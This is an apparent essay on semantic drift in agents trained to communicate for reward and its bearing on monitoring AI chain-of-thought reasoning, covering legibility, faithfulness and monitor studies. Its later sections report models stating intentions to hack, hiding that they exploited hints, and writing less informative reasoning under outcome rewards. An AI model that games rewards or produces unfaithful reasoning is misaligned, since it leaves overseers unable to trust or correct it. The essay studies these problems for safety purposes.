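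The speaker in this test could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and true. When the reward affected only this choice, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the reward could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. Checking the messages for fluency and accuracy would not have revealed this drop.

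The same paper tried a KL penalty with the speaker's original captioning model as the reference. Without the penalty, training for reward led to messages such as "it is camping camping", and people picked the right scene 62% of the time. With the penalty, they picked it 69% of the time, still below the 78% for the best captioning model that had never been trained for reward.

Human success was highest, at 86%, with a speaker whose captioning model stayed frozen. The model produced 20 candidate sentences, and the reward trained only a separate component that chose among them. But the reward cannot improve the candidates, so this approach depends on the frozen model producing a suitable sentence by itself.

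### Returning to human examples

Another way to limit drift is to keep teaching the agents human language while they practise. Lowe, Gupta, Kiela and colleagues named this supervised self-play in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020). The term covers any training that combines practice between agents with imitation of human examples, including the naming practice in the 2016 referential game. Supervised self-play is also related to the KL penalty. Imitation makes human sentences more probable for the agent, which amounts to minimising KL(Q‖P), where Q now stands for human language and the two distributions are in the reverse order from the penalty.

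Lowe and colleagues found that agents should learn from human examples before they practise with each other. Agents that started by inventing a code had to unlearn it, and did so badly. In a small game with ten words for ten types of object, later examples corrected only the words they covered, so two words could end up with the same meaning. Agents that began with the examples used practice to match the remaining words to the remaining objects.

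In a harder game with photographs and English captions, one round of lessons followed by practice was not enough, and alternating between the two worked much better. The agents' performance with human language usually fell after each block of practice, then rose above its earlier level after the next block of lessons. Freezing the speaker during practice helped a little more. These tests measured how well a listener understood English, so they are less direct evidence of what a speaker would write.

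Lu and colleagues developed a method that needs no human examples after the start, which they called seeded iterated learning. It works in a cycle:

1. Copy the current agent (the student) to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher for reward, 4,000 steps in the translation game.
3. Have the teacher translate French sentences into English.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps, then let the German agent adjust to the student.

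The student becomes the starting point for the next cycle. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with little time picks up the regular patterns in what it hears and misses many of the oddities. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

In the translation game, seeded iterated learning raised the German score from 15.68 to 28.29 BLEU, while the English score stayed at 29.4. Lu and colleagues compared this with a version of the grounded agents whose English score had fallen by 2.4 points. The advantage is smaller against the grounded agents with the caption model, which lost only 0.9 points, but seeded iterated learning used neither pictures nor a language model.

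The reward pushed the agents away from English throughout. When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and kept training for reward, the English score dropped sharply each time while the German score kept rising. The protected agent could also write bad sentences while its score held steady. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". It had handled rare words poorly even before the game, when it translated the same caption as "a man named after a rock man".

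Supervised self-play did about as well in these tests when the human examples had a moderate weight, scoring 29.73 in English and 27.35 in German. A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that this did not last. The English score collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse. It came just as the human examples and the game began to push the agent's parameters in opposite directions, possibly because the examples were talks and the game used captions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave lower probabilities to human translations. Using human examples to train the teacher reduced both problems.

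In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), Jacob, Lewis and Andreas changed the task instead. In their strategy game, one agent gave orders in English and another carried them out. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an agent that misread "swordman" as "spearman" tended to win more, and the meaning of the order began to shift. They then had one agent take orders from several others, each playing under rules that favoured different units. A misreading that helped under one set of rules could hurt under another, and the agent built the wrong unit less often.

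## Why does language drift matter for understanding what AI systems are doing?

Lee and colleagues could tell that "punk" meant "child" because they had the correct English sentence beside every message. People who read the output of current AI systems usually have nothing to compare it with. Many of these systems produce text called a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it to check what the system is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes automated monitors that scan this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. Models have sometimes stated such intentions outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

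Drift threatens this kind of check if people learn something about an AI system by reading its messages and reasoning, and if a reward for outcomes doesn't depend on whether people can read the text or whether its words keep their usual meanings. In that case, a system's performance can improve while its text becomes less informative.

The 2019 drift paper contains only part of this argument and no theory of AI safety. Lee and colleagues wrote that keeping an agent's English intact while maximising its reward would have "obvious benefits for interpretability and interaction with humans". One use they had in mind was training chatbots to be more engaging or consistent without spoiling their grammar. Korbak and colleagues made the link with oversight explicit by listing drift among the reasons chains of thought might become harder to monitor. They cited the 2020 experiments by Lazaridou and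 colleagues, which built on the 2019 paper, as evidence.

### Three ways that reading can fail

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can follow the text | "watching on the table table table table" | Reading it |
| The text is readable, but a word has changed meaning | "punk" used for "child" | Knowing what the text should say |
| The text is clear, but does not reflect what led to the output | A model follows a hint in the question and explains its answer on other grounds | Changing the hint to see whether the answer changes |

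The text in the first case lacks what researchers call legibility, and the text in the third lacks what they call faithfulness. In the second case, the text may be easy to follow and may even reflect what led to the output, but the reader misinterprets it.

A changed meaning is harder to notice than garbled text, because a familiar word can look normal to a reader and get a high probability from a model of English. "Punk" was fairly easy to notice in captions about toddlers, but if the agents had used "man" for "child", many of the sentences would have seemed normal. Lazaridou and colleagues found the private meaning of "Mike has a hat" only because people played the same game and did worse than the trained listener.

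Sullivan and Koller give a recent example from a small language model that they rewarded for correct answers to arithmetic problems. In one solution, the model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, which the problem never stated.

The 2019 experiment measured the first two failures but not the third. Agent B never saw the French sentence, so anything it got right came from A's message or a good guess. But a model that writes a chain of thought still has access to the question and can work out part of the answer without writing it down. *TRACE* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that models' answers can stay the same when researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning, and that reasoning models that exploit a hint mention it less than half the time.

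### How much can people learn from the reasoning?

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only through the words the model writes, so a long enough calculation in which each step depends on the last must pass through the text. This is a reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative.

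Korbak and colleagues conclude that models need to write down some of their reasoning for sufficiently difficult tasks. On easier tasks, they may do so only out of habit. Even when models need to write down their reasoning, people may not be able to understand it, but the researchers expect that they usually will, because models first learn language from human text.

Tests of current models support the first premise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. But Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so people may be able to check a shrinking share of its work this way.

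### Does rewarding outcomes make text less readable?

The second premise is true of some well-known training methods. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded it for correct answers and the right output format, without directly considering the content of its reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller prove what such a reward allows. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning and y for the correct answer. The model's expected reward on that question is its probability of giving the correct answer,

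π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible z. Nothing in this formula depends on whether z is English. If the model replaced each English text with a different string of symbols and drew the same answers from the new strings, its reward would stay the same. The reward therefore sets no limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does set one.

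This shows that drift is possible, but not that it will happen. The same paper's theorem that limiting drift limits reward is also less worrying for readability than it sounds, because its measure of drift covers the reasoning and the answer together. A model counts as drifting if it stops giving wrong answers that people sometimes give, even if its reasoning reads the same as before. Sullivan and Koller reply that the meaning of the reasoning must have changed if people associate it with a wrong answer and it now leads to a right one. Their reply is more convincing for problems that people cannot solve than for those where the model has only become more certain.

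They also ran an experiment with three small models on school mathematics problems. They trained each model in two ways, by rewarding correct answers and by having it imitate worked solutions. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had other small models guess the final answer from the part that remained, without seeing the question.

For the Llama and Gemma models, the readers guessed less well from the reasoning of the reward-trained versions, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For the Qwen model there was almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to Qwen already being able to solve many of the problems, so that it mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the others had to discover new behaviour. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The test also favours reasoning that gives away the answer early,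 which is not quite the same as being easy to read.

Reward-trained copies of the same model, whether Llama or Gemma, also had more trouble following each other than imitation-trained copies did. This suggests that language drifted differently in each training run, much as each new group of agents invents its own code.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that rewarding outcomes can also make reasoning more informative. They trained two models with rewards only for accuracy and format. In most of their tests, they planted hints in questions and checked whether a second model could detect from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. The score multiplies the share of these cases that the second model flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If those shares are 80% and 75%, the score is 0.6.

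In the first 300 training steps, the average score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training material. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by a further −0.04 to 0.09. Tasks that involved following detailed instructions helped the most, and the score did not reliably rise when the models' abilities improved.

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared the starting score with the best one in the first 300 steps. The score also combines legibility with faithfulness, so it can rise without the wording becoming closer to ordinary English. But the study is good evidence against the idea that rewarding outcomes always makes reasoning less informative.

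The 2019 agents are an imperfect guide to what will happen in large models. They were small networks that had learned English only from translated talks, and a model trained on far more human text may keep to ordinary usage better. Agents A and B were also separate networks that had to adapt to each other, while a reasoning model writes its chain of thought and then uses it itself. A word's meaning can therefore change without a second agent having to learn the new one, which might make drift easier. But the model can also bypass the text, which A and B could not do. Messages between today's AI agents are a closer parallel to the 2019 experiment than one model's reasoning is.

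### How readable is the reasoning of current models?

Sullivan and Koller reproduce a very strange passage of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the research group METR. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also describe a 2025 study by Jose, who found that models did considerably worse when he removed the passages that seemed like nonsense. This suggests that at least some of the apparent nonsense was useful to the models, as "punk" was to the translation agents.

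Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a similar observation by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who saw leading reasoning models depart from standard English and use words in ways that seem unnatural to people. Davies and Bearman also note that an OpenAI report on a case of misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning.

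DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a different problem. It switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller write that its developers found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. They add that mixing languages may not be true drift, since bilingual people do it too.

The best available measurements are more reassuring. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade reasoning from 0 (unintelligible, or in a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). They converted the average grades to percentages:

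| Model | Legibility |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33% |

No piece of reasoning scored below 2. These results don't contradict the reports of strange wording, because Emmons and colleagues tested only five models, on hard benchmark questions that the models answered correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may overstate how well people could monitor the models in practice.

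The scale might also miss a change of meaning. Grades fell sharply when the researchers replaced words with random ones while keeping the grammar, but a grader would have much more trouble spotting one word consistently swapped for another that still made sense. Emmons and colleagues state that legibility is distinct from faithfulness, and they grade separately whether the reasoning contains all the steps a person would need. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a reason for the separate grade: coherent reasoning can skip critical steps that only a strong model could fill in.

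Davies and Bearman want developers to publish such measurements regularly. They say monitoring depends on five conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, be readable, and reflect the model's actual computation. A monitor must also be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and must do better with it than with actions alone. To measure readability, they propose averaging scores on the 0-to-4 scale from a grader whose ratings researchers have checked against human ratings.

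They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some evidence about legibility but define and measure it differently. Google DeepMind, whose measure is in line with the proposal, describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but also says that monitoring the model is "more challenging compared to past models". A high legibility score therefore isn't enough to show that a model is easy to monitor.

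The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that changes in wording may be a small part of the current problem. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how much monitors can learn from Astra's chain of thought, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, most of the difference disappeared.

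Some of the remaining gap involved faithfulness. In one set of health questions, a change OpenAI made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the explanations in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change. In a coding test, Astra's wording was somewhat more euphemistic and less legible than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

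### Should developers reward readable reasoning?

Lee and colleagues addressed drift by adding readability to the reward. The main objection to doing this with a chain of thought is that it may make the reasoning less faithful, because a model can earn a reward for how its reasoning looks by changing the text without changing what drives its answers. Korbak and colleagues raise this concern about any training that directly shapes the reasoning, including rewards for a certain style or for leaving out offensive content.

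The translation game provides a small example of a related problem, in which messages become more fluent but lose some of their content. On the TED talks, adding a reward for probable English reduced the share of adjectives that the agents kept from 32% to 21%, though nouns and verbs hardly changed.

Korbak and colleagues also say that shaping the reasoning might lead models to reason more safely and could help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. They suggest that a large improvement in a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. The risk may also depend on what developers reward. Rewarding a model for keeping to one language creates less incentive to leave something out of its reasoning than penalising it for admitting a mistake.

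In the translation game, visual grounding reversed the loss of adjectives, because the picture gave an independent record of what the message should convey. Developers have no comparable record of a model's reasoning. Emmons and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it either. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good can also change the reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its chain of thought, yet it still became less informative.
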